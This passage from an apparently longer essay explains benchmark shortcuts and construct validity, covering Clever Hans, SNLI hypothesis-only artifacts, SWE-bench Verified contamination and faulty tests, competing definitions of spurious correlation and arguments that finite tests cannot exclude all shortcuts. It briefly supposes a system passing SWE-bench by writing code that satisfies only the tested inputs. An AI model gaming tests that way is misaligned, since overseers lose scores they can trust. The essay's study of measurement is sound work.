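# Can any dataset prevent all shortcuts, and how do designers decide that a benchmark measures the capability it claims to?

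## Benchmarks and how a system can pass one without the capability

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, track progress, and support claims about what a system can do, such as understand English or repair software. A score alone doesn't establish such a capability, because a system can reach right answers by a route that has nothing to do with it. Researchers call such a route a shortcut, though they disagree about the exact definition. Shortcuts are common. *Data and its (dis)contents*, a 2020 survey by Paullada, Raji and colleagues, lists them in well-known tests of reading comprehension, argument reasoning and other supposed proofs of language understanding.

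### The parts of a benchmark

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which was built to test whether a system can judge how two sentences relate. Each item pairs a sentence called the premise with a second sentence called the hypothesis. The system must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or might be true or false (neutral). For example, the correct answer for the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is entailment.

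A gold answer is the answer that a benchmark's designers treat as correct. Five people chose a label for each item in the SNLI test set, and a label with at least three votes became the gold answer. About 2% of the pairs that went through this vote had no majority, and Bowman and colleagues left those out of their experiments. A metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. The metric here is accuracy, the percentage of items on which the system's label matches the gold answer.

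SNLI is split into 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for adjusting a system during development and 10,000 for the final test. A system that had only memorized the training pairs would gain little on the test pairs, which are new to it, and Bowman and colleagues made sure that no photo caption used as a premise appeared in more than one part. The split does not protect against shortcuts based on the writers' habits, because the same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so any such habit appears in both.

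If a system scores 90% on 10,000 sentence pairs, the score shows only that its labels matched the gold labels on 9,000 of them. The claim that the system can reason about what sentences imply also covers pairs that nobody has written yet and how the system arrives at its answers. Paullada and colleagues, following the linguist David Schlangen, explain this gap by distinguishing two ways of defining a task. An intensional definition describes the relation between input and output, for instance "the label states whether the premise entails the hypothesis". An extensional definition is the list of input-output pairs in the dataset. Systems are trained and scored on the list, but the people who report the scores usually make claims about the relation.

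How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is for. If the task is itself the intended use, such as transcribing recorded speech, the test recordings only need to resemble the ones the system will meet in service. If the task stands for a cognitive capability, Paullada and colleagues require evidence that success relies on capabilities that can be defined apart from the task and that transfer to other tasks. A high score alone is not enough evidence of this. Psychologists who design tests for people call this requirement construct validity.

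### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a horse named Hans with counting frames and elementary school methods. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, to give 9/10. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time, named musical notes and worked out the date of a given Friday. He answered strangers even when his master was away, which seemed to rule out fraud. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse and unanimously declared that they had found no tricks.

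Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that followed. His controls, described in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), began with some trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present did. When Hans had to read a number from a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner could also see it and 8% of the time if only Hans could. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 when the same problems were repeated with questioners who knew the answers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that no one could blame the failures on a tired or confused horse.

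Von Osten's side had another explanation, that Hans could tell when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. Pfungst ruled this out with a second control, in which he fitted the horse with large blinders and had questioners ask for numbers they knew. Hans was right 89% of the time with the questioner in view and 6% of the time with the questioner out of view, so he needed to see something to answer correctly.

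Hans needed to see a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, they raised their heads slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until the count reached 14, and got 14. This last step makes the case unusually strong, because the blinders had shown that Hans depended on some visible cue, and these deliberately caused wrong answers showed that the head movement was enough to determine his answer, whatever the question.

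The earlier demonstrations had failed to expose the cue, though serious people conducted them. The September commission had set out to detect deliberate signals. Each member watched a different part of von Osten's body, such as the eyes or the right hand, but the movement was too small for any of them to notice. Changing the questioner did not help, because the new questioner also knew the answer and made the same movement. Harder questions about fractions and calendar dates made Hans more impressive, but they did not expose the cue either, because the questioner still knew the answers.

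The commission ran a few trials in which von Osten did not know the number given to Hans. Hans mostly tapped that number back instead of performing the sum. The commission nonetheless recorded the results as surprising and suggested that the errors might have come from a misunderstanding of the instructions. Pfungst later pointed to a likelier source of the correct number, which was that other people in the courtyard may have had it in mind.

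Hans had learned something real and difficult. Von Osten gave him bread or carrots for right answers, and Stumpf concluded that over the years the horse had learned to watch his master's posture because it earned the reward. The reward depended on the answer, not on how Hans reached it. The same is true for a machine-learning system trained by adjusting it until its outputs match the gold answers.

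### Natural language inference without the premise

To collect SNLI, Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker received the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became hypotheses. Because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, the three labels are almost equally common, and always guessing the most frequent one gives 34.3% accuracy on the test set.

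In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText on the hypotheses in the SNLI corpus without their premises. FastText is an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Nobody can work out whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a sentence they have not read, so the program should have scored close to chance on a sound test of inference. It got 67.0% right. On MultiNLI, a later corpus made in the same way from more varied texts, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where guessing gives about 35%.

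To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A value above zero means the word favours the label. They also added 100 to every count to keep very rare words from topping the list by accident. The words they found fit closely with the example the workers had been reading, which used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

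| What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions | Words that gave the label away |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true (entailment) | "There are animals outdoors." | outdoors, outside, animal, instrument, least |
| Might be true (neutral) | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | tall, sad, first, favorite |
| Definitely false (contradiction) | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

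A worker who needs a true caption (entailment) quickly can make the original vaguer, so that dogs become animals, a guitar becomes an instrument, and three people become "at least" two. For a caption that might be true (neutral), the worker can add a detail the picture cannot settle, such as a purpose or a mood. For a false one (contradiction), the worker can negate something or choose an activity, such as sleeping, that rules out nearly everything else. "Cat" is probably common in false captions because so many of the photographs show dogs. The example of entailment shown to workers contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral example contains a purpose clause. The captions workers wrote for those labels often share these features, and Gururangan and colleagues infer that the examples primed them. They did not test this by collecting a second corpus with different examples, but the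 match seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

A hypothesis's length was also a clue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks were neutral. About half of those with five or fewer were entailments, apparently because workers often made a true caption by cutting words from the original.

None of these clues is strong alone. Of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, the most frequent, "sleeping", occurs in only 3.2% of the contradictions. The program reached 67% by adding up many weak hints, so a designer who read through the items would have noticed little wrong, even if every label were correct. In 98% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues validated, at least three of the five judges agreed on the label. That agreement shows that the gold answers are right, but it could not have shown whether anyone needs the premise to reach them.

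Full systems, which did receive the premise, might still have used it properly and ignored the clues. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test set into "Easy" items, which the hypothesis-only program had got right, and "Hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems, the Densely Interactive Inference Network, scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The other two showed gaps of similar size. These figures suggest that the systems relied heavily on the clues, although some Hard items may also be difficult for unrelated reasons. Since the best system got nearly three quarters of the Hard items right, it must also have used something the hypothesis-only program did not, either the premise or subtler clues. The overall score of 86.5% does not show how much it relied on each.

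Shortcuts can arise even without hurried crowdworkers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by the language model GPT-4. Later researchers have developed a range of related tests that withhold part of each item.

### Where a shortcut can lie

The shortcut in SNLI was in the items themselves. Researchers call a pattern like this, which comes from how people made the dataset, an artifact. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, illustrates two other ways a system can score well without the capability being tested.

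SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks taken from the public history of open-source software projects. The system receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a fix. The grader, meaning whatever turns a system's output into a score, is here a set of automatic tests that the system is not shown. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it.

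One reason was contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a system's training data. The faults and their repairs had been on the public internet for years, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to fifteen turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair, or wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. Given little more than a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair, including the line numbers. This shows that the models had been exposed to those tasks before. OpenAI also reports evidence that such exposure makes success more likely, but it does not estimate how many points of a score come from memory.

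The other reason was the grader. It uses tests as a proxy for whether a fault has been fixed, and tests can err in both directions. A system could take a shortcut by submitting a change that returns the expected result only for the inputs in the tests, which would pass without fixing anything. OpenAI's audit mostly found the opposite error, in which tests reject working solutions. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed, most often for this reason. Those flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up roughly one in six of the whole benchmark. The tests for one of them check for a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions.

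Contamination helps a model more when a benchmark has faults of this kind. Another task could be passed only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not require, so a good programmer working from the description alone would probably have failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the software had gained a parameter of that name around that version.

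It helps to know where a shortcut lies, because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. If Bowman and colleagues had kept the SNLI test set secret, no system could have memorised it, but the word "nobody" in a hypothesis would still have predicted the contradiction label. Rewriting the hypotheses to balance such words across the labels, as Gururangan and colleagues suggest, would not stop a model from memorising the new answers if they were in its training data. Neither measure fixes a grader that accepts bad work.

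Pfungst had one horse and one cue, and he could switch the cue on and off. A benchmark designer has to account for cues that nobody has found yet, in systems that do not exist yet. Can any finite set of items exclude all of these cues, and if not, what would justify trusting a score?

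## What counts as a shortcut

Whether a benchmark can exclude every shortcut depends on what counts as one, and researchers disagree about that. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation "spurious", meaning roughly that a system should not use it. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it harms people (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% used the usual statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal.

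The reasons for calling something a shortcut often apply to the same case, which hides the disagreement. Bell and Wang give the example of a system trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It learned to spot a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, relying on it fails at other hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

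A spurious correlation is a property of data, whereas a shortcut is something a system does. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) connects the two: a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The definitions come apart in these six cases:

- The word "cat" in an SNLI hypothesis signals contradiction.
- The word "not" in a hypothesis signals contradiction.
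- The word "amazing" in a film review signals that the reviewer liked the film.
- A system recognises a cow by the grass around it.
- A system has to give the height of a refrigerator in a picture, and answers from memory of how tall refrigerators usually are.
- A system decides whether a number is divisible by 3 by checking whether the sum of its digits is. This rule of thumb never fails.

### Correlations with no apparent reason

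Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, trace through several papers a definition of a shortcut as a correlation between a feature and an answer for no apparent reason. "Cat" fits this definition best, since cats have no special connection with contradiction, although the correlation probably exists because many of the photographs show dogs. "No reason" therefore has to mean no reason that belongs to the task, and someone has to decide which reasons belong.

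The word "not" is a hard case. Negating a sentence is a normal way to contradict it, so the correlation between "not" and contradiction partly reflects how English works, but it also reflects the habits of hurried workers. Schwartz and Stanovsky call the definition somewhat subjective for this reason. The definition also fails to cover the cow example, because cows stand on grass for a good reason.

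### Rules that fail in new contexts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. They illustrate this with a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a system might learn into four levels:

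1. All possible rules, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training pictures. Some of these fail on any other picture.
3. Rules that also work on an i.i.d. test set, which consists of new pictures drawn independently from the same distribution as the training pictures. At least three rules do so here: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
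4. The intended rule, shape, which also works when position and size vary.

Shortcuts are the rules that reach the third level but not the fourth. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the answer. An i.i.d. test could not have revealed this, because all three rules pass it.

Grass is a shortcut by this definition, since systems that rely on it fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The word "cat" would presumably fail as a cue when the photograph shows a cat. "Not" also qualifies, because negation words are correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). "Amazing" is less clear, because it misleads only in reviews that negate it or use it sarcastically.

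It is harder to decide whether relying on the typical size of a refrigerator counts as a shortcut. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that some kinds of object in a test of spatial understanding, such as dishwashers, barely vary in size. A system that has memorised typical sizes would still give good answers in kitchens it has never seen. It would also give them without the picture, so those answers would not show that it can judge size by sight.

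A definition based on failure has to specify the contexts in which failure counts. Bell and Wang point out that no rule can work on every possible distribution of data, because the correlation it uses won't hold in some of them. If a correlation had to hold everywhere, every correlation would be spurious. Researchers therefore choose which contexts matter, which requires some idea of what the system should be doing. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds that spurious features must be "non-essential", such as background or texture, but which features are essential depends on the task.

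### Every correlation with a single feature

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, tried to avoid judging correlations one at a time. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input, taken alone, carries information about the answer. If x_i is a feature and y the answer, then

p(y | x_i) is uniform for every feature i.

If no single feature gives any information about the answer, each of two possible answers has a probability of 1/2 whichever feature is present, and each of SNLI's three labels has a probability of 1/3. Gardner and colleagues argue that language understanding is a problem of this kind, because the meaning of a text comes from how its parts combine. Any correlation between a single word and the answer is then spurious, even a very weak one. In SNLI, for example, "for" and "to" correlate with the neutral label, and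 "there" and "near" correlate with entailment.

The word "amazing" is the most controversial case. Gardner and colleagues accept that it helps a system sort film reviews. But they argue that a competent reader knows it can appear in negative reviews and would not decide from it alone, so a test of understanding must remove the advantage the word gives.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that people do rely on such expectations. Someone asked who the president of the United States is will assume that the question is about the present, even without a stated date. Similarly, a reader who sees only the word "amazing" should probably guess that the review is favourable. Schwartz and Stanovsky regard this use of default meanings as a central part of understanding language. Both sides agree that "amazing" usually, but not always, signals praise. They disagree about whether the capability being tested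 is only combining words correctly, or also includes making sensible guesses when there is too little context.

The definition also depends on what counts as a single feature. Gardner and colleagues mostly treat each word as a feature, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that a pair of words such as "very good" can mislead a system in the same way. In the divisibility case, the sum of a long number's digits determines the answer, even though any single digit gives almost no information about it.

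Gardner and colleagues make an exception for rules that almost never fail. One of their examples is deciding whether a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun. In "She has a photo of the lake", "of the lake" belongs with "photo", not with "has". The combination of "have" and "of" nearly always works this way, so it strongly predicts the answer, but they say it is not an artifact because the grammar leaves almost no choice. The exception seems right, but its justification comes from knowledge of English, not from the formula.

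### Features that do not cause the answer

Another approach is to consider what would happen if the feature were different. Changing the director's name in a film review does not change whether the review is favourable, so it should not change a system's answer either. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formally defines this requirement as counterfactual invariance. This definition works well for the cow example, since a cow moved from grass to sand is still a cow.

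Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed that this approach and the single-feature definition can give opposite results. He used a toy language whose sentences have three parts, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "delicious". Only the second and third parts affect whether the sentence is favourable. Suppose that half the sentences concern pizza and half sushi, that half of all sentences are favourable, and that reviewers tend to prefer pizza. Then

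p(favourable | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

where α measures the strength of the preference and lies between −1 and 1. If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are favourable. The word "pizza" therefore carries information about the answer, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change the answer.

Conversely, a word can affect a sentence's meaning without predicting its label on its own. Suppose that favourable sentences are evenly split between the patterns "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and unfavourable ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" then each occur equally often in favourable and unfavourable sentences, so neither word alone predicts the label, even though changing either one reverses the meaning.

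In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to describe words like "not". The probability of necessity is the chance that the answer would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item without it would produce the answer. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency, because removing it from a contradiction usually changes the answer, but adding it to a sentence does not reliably create a contradiction. A good system therefore has to use "not" together with the words around it rather than alone. Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from what a model had learned significantly reduced its performance.

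They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. Read strictly, this makes nearly everything in language spurious, because context can change the effect of almost any word. They acknowledge this and suggest treating features with low spuriousness as acceptable in practice.

Like "not", the word "cat" can affect the correct answer. If the premise is about two dogs running, "Two cats are running" is a contradiction, and changing "cats" to "dogs" makes it an entailment. But the general association between cats and contradiction, which comes from the choice of photographs, is irrelevant to the answer. A causal analysis has to separate these two sources of the correlation, which counting words and labels cannot do.

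Some correlations are reliable without being causal. Bell and Wang mention that the brightness of the night and the range of the tides vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Statisticians call this kind of correlation spurious, but someone could still use it to predict the tides.

| Case | No apparent reason | Fails in new contexts | Any single-feature correlation | Changing the feature leaves the answer the same |
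|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" signals contradiction | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut | Not in every item |
| "Not" signals contradiction | Disputed | Shortcut | Shortcut | Not a shortcut unless used alone |
| "Amazing" signals praise | Not a shortcut | Depends on the reviews | Shortcut | Not a shortcut unless used alone |
| Grass signals a cow | Not a shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut if grass counts as one feature | Shortcut |
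| Refrigerator's height from memory | Not a shortcut | Rarely fails | Shortcut if the definition extends to numbers | Not a shortcut, since naming another object changes the answer |
| Digit sum shows divisibility by 3 | Not a shortcut | Not a shortcut | Shortcut if the sum counts as one feature | Not a shortcut |

Eisenstein notes that neither of the two approaches he compares can explain why researchers object to "not" more than to words like "delicious". He concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the particular task.

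### Shortcuts as a threat to validity

Brown and colleagues define shortcuts by the purpose of the test. In a task designed to measure visual understanding, a non-visual shortcut is any pattern, "regardless of origin", that makes the picture unnecessary. This includes answering the refrigerator question from memory, however reliable that memory is. It also includes skewed answers, as in the counting questions of the spatial benchmark VSI-Bench, where more than half of the correct answers are "2".

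Educational testing has long had a more general version of the idea of a shortcut. A construct is the capability or other attribute that a test's designers want to measure. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two major threats to the claim that a score measures its construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also depend on something else. Construct under-representation means the test leaves out important parts of the construct.

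Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. If a history test uses needlessly difficult language, poor readers get lower scores than their knowledge of history deserves. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. The opposite is construct-irrelevant easiness, where something in the test lets people succeed without the construct. His examples include stray clues in the format of a question, which closely resemble "nobody" in an SNLI hypothesis, and a reading passage that some test-takers already know well, which resembles contamination. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, add the newer case of a candidate who hands in the AI's answer in a test of skill at working with AI.

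A shortcut is a way of scoring well on a benchmark without using the construct, the capability the benchmark claims to measure. It is an instance of construct-irrelevant easiness, and it counts as a shortcut even if it never fails.

Under-representation is a different problem, in which a benchmark tests only part of the capability it claims to measure. Suppose a benchmark for visual understanding contains only counting questions, and a system answers them by counting the objects. The system has taken no shortcut, but its score does not show that it can judge distances or recognise faces. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Deleting every SNLI item that contains "not" would stop systems from exploiting the word, but the benchmark would no longer test that form of negation. The two problems can also share a cause. If a dataset shows cows only on grass, it omits the harder task of recognising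 them elsewhere and lets a system succeed by recognising grass. Messick holds that both problems are present in every assessment.

### The same cue under different constructs

If a shortcut is a way around the construct, the same cue can be a shortcut in one benchmark and part of the skill in another. In Messick's example, the ability to explain ideas clearly is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teaching standards included it in a broader construct called "mathematical power".

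*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same point with pictures of land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task is to classify the birds in the same pictures by habitat, the water is relevant and the birds' characteristics become spurious.

Some film reviews in the IMDB collection contain a rating such as "8/10". In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) changed the rating in 100 such reviews to 1 if the review was favourable and 10 if it was unfavourable. This reversed the model's prediction in 38% of them. They call the rating an artifact, but note that this assumes the task is to infer the reviewer's opinion from ordinary prose. If the task were to find out what the reviewer thought by any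 means, ignoring "8/10" would be a mistake.

Whether a rule that never fails is a shortcut also depends on the construct. Adding up a number's digits to check whether it is divisible by 3 is an excellent method if the construct is the ability to recognize such numbers, but a shortcut if the construct is the ability to do long division. Because the rule always gives the right answer, test errors will not reveal its use. Testers faced a similar question when they began to allow calculators. Peh and colleagues observe that each new tool changed the construct from what people can do unaided to what they can do with the tool.

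A designer who has not defined the construct therefore cannot say which of these cues to exclude. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the construct or none.

### Cues that no reasonable construct includes

A designer might reply that some cues are plainly illegitimate, so designers don't need a precise definition. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes a benchmark built to contain such cues. A system must find the documents that hold the evidence for an answer, and those documents more often have short filenames, sit in shallow directories or appear early in the search results. The experimenters can change these features without altering the question, the correct answer or the underlying records. It is hard to imagine a definition of finding evidence that includes preferring short filenames, or a definition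 of counting that includes answering "2" to every counting question.

This reply is correct about such cues. Designers can remove them before settling the details of the construct, because they only need to know, for instance, that a visual test should require the picture. But the reply does not help with "not", "amazing" or the refrigerator, where the disagreement is about the construct itself. Even the list in *Bad Genius* contains a debatable item. A real search engine puts relevant documents first, so using the order of results could be sensible in a test of practical research skill.

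Some cues are also hard to judge because people cannot perceive them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses evidence that neural networks detect such cues in images and that the cues help them predict correctly. A cue of this kind might be a real property of the objects or a by-product of the method, as lens flare is in photography. Buckner argues that researchers do not yet have a theory for telling these apart. Until they do, a designer with a clear definition of visual understanding may still not know whether a system that uses such a cue has taken a shortcut.

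## Why a finite set of items cannot exclude every shortcut

Even if a designer has defined the construct exactly and can tell, for any rule a system might follow, whether it uses the construct, logic would still prevent a benchmark from excluding every shortcut. In the argument below, a function is any rule that assigns one output to each possible input.

1. A benchmark fixes the correct output for a finite number of inputs.
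2. Many functions give the correct output for all of those inputs and differ on the rest.
3. Some of those functions do not use the construct.
4. Therefore a perfect score does not establish that a system uses the construct.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of tasting oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions from bowls to tastiness. Someone who has tasted six kinds has eliminated all but four of these functions, which differ only in how they classify the two remaining kinds.

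Larger tasks leave far more open. If an input consists of 20 bits, meaning 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A test of 10,000 of them leaves 1,038,576 untested. If every answer is yes or no, the number of functions with a perfect score is

2^(1,048,576 − 10,000) = 2^1,038,576,

which has more than 312,000 digits. Each further item halves the number, but it reaches one only when the test includes every input.

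One example is enough to establish the third premise. A lookup table that stores the 10,000 correct answers and returns "no" for any other input gets a perfect score without reasoning about the inputs.

### Goodman's emeralds and Block's machine

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same problem in all learning from experience. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* he invented the word "grue". His definition, quoted in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, applies the word to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If every emerald examined before t was green, every one was also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis predicts that emeralds not examined before t are blue. Learning from experience therefore requires a distinction between predicates that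 people can extend to new cases and predicates that they cannot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, and the observations alone do not supply that distinction.

The items in a benchmark are like the examined emeralds. A model that has memorised a public benchmark is close to a real case of grue, because it reliably answers items published before its training but may fail on similar items written later.

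In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that takes the Turing Test by looking up its replies. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which. Block's programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies sensibly. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next sentence. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. They could prepare a similar machine for a test of any other fixed length.

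A fixed benchmark is much easier to cheat than the judge in Block's thought experiment. Block's machine looks up its replies in a list of sensible conversations, so it needs an answer to everything the judge might type. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of these make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the list has 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied to the objection that nobody could build this machine by saying that it only had to be logically possible, because his purpose was to refute a definition of intelligence. Benchmark designers have to worry only about systems that someone could build, and these include a lookup table for a published benchmark of 10,000 items, which needs only 10,000 entries.

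Some philosophers reject Block's diagnosis. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, for instance, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. Whether a look-up table could have a capability depends on what a capability is, but the table gets a perfect score either way.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert first published in the 1990s, seem to make the situation worse. A learner that has data on six kinds of oatmeal has to guess about the other two. Four functions are still possible. Both guesses are right under one of them, one guess is right under two, and neither is right under the last. The average accuracy is 50%, whatever method the learner uses. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a scientist who chooses the learning method that did best on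 held-out data with one who deliberately chooses the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well on inputs outside their data.

It does not follow that all methods are equally good in practice or that a test score is worthless, because the average gives every function the same weight, including functions whose known cases have no bearing on the unknown ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything. Wolpert uses the assumption, without recommending it, to show that any preference for one method over another depends on some belief about which problems are likely. This includes the preference for judging systems by hidden test sets.

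The argument about benchmarks does not depend on equal weights. It shows that a system can score perfectly while using a shortcut, but designers also need to know whether real systems with equal scores differ in ways that matter.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. To test whether such models behave differently on other data, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. They then compared the resulting models on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness.

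Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The wider spread shows that copies with nearly identical standard scores had learned different things, whereas the low average could simply mean that pixelated pictures are hard. The standard scores did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated pictures. Copies of a larger model, trained first on 300 million other images, also varied much more on some kinds of damaged pictures than on the standard test.

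In their language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues studied a recognised shortcut, matching pronouns with professions by gender. They trained the language model BERT five times, then trained 20 copies of each version to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers then gave them sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone named by profession or to someone else, and the wording settled which. They measured how closely each model's tendency to match pronouns with professions by gender followed the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The standard test could not have separated the models that relied heavily on gender from those that relied on it less.

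Here, several strategies worked about equally well on the data, and which one a model learned was a matter of chance. This differs from the usual account of shortcuts, in which a flaw in the data makes the shortcut the best available strategy. If that were the whole explanation, identically trained models should all have the same defect.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. Nobody can tell these two pairs of values apart from early case counts, but in the standard equations about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

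*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulated model comparisons using published estimates of the variation between random seeds in medical imaging. Including this variation raised the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

### Real systems prefer simple rules

A critic could object that training does not pick a function at random from 2^1,038,576 candidates. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and a rule that works on exactly 10,000 items and fails elsewhere is usually complicated. With strong enough assumptions, a finite test can be conclusive. For example, if a system's outputs must lie on a straight line, two points determine all the others.

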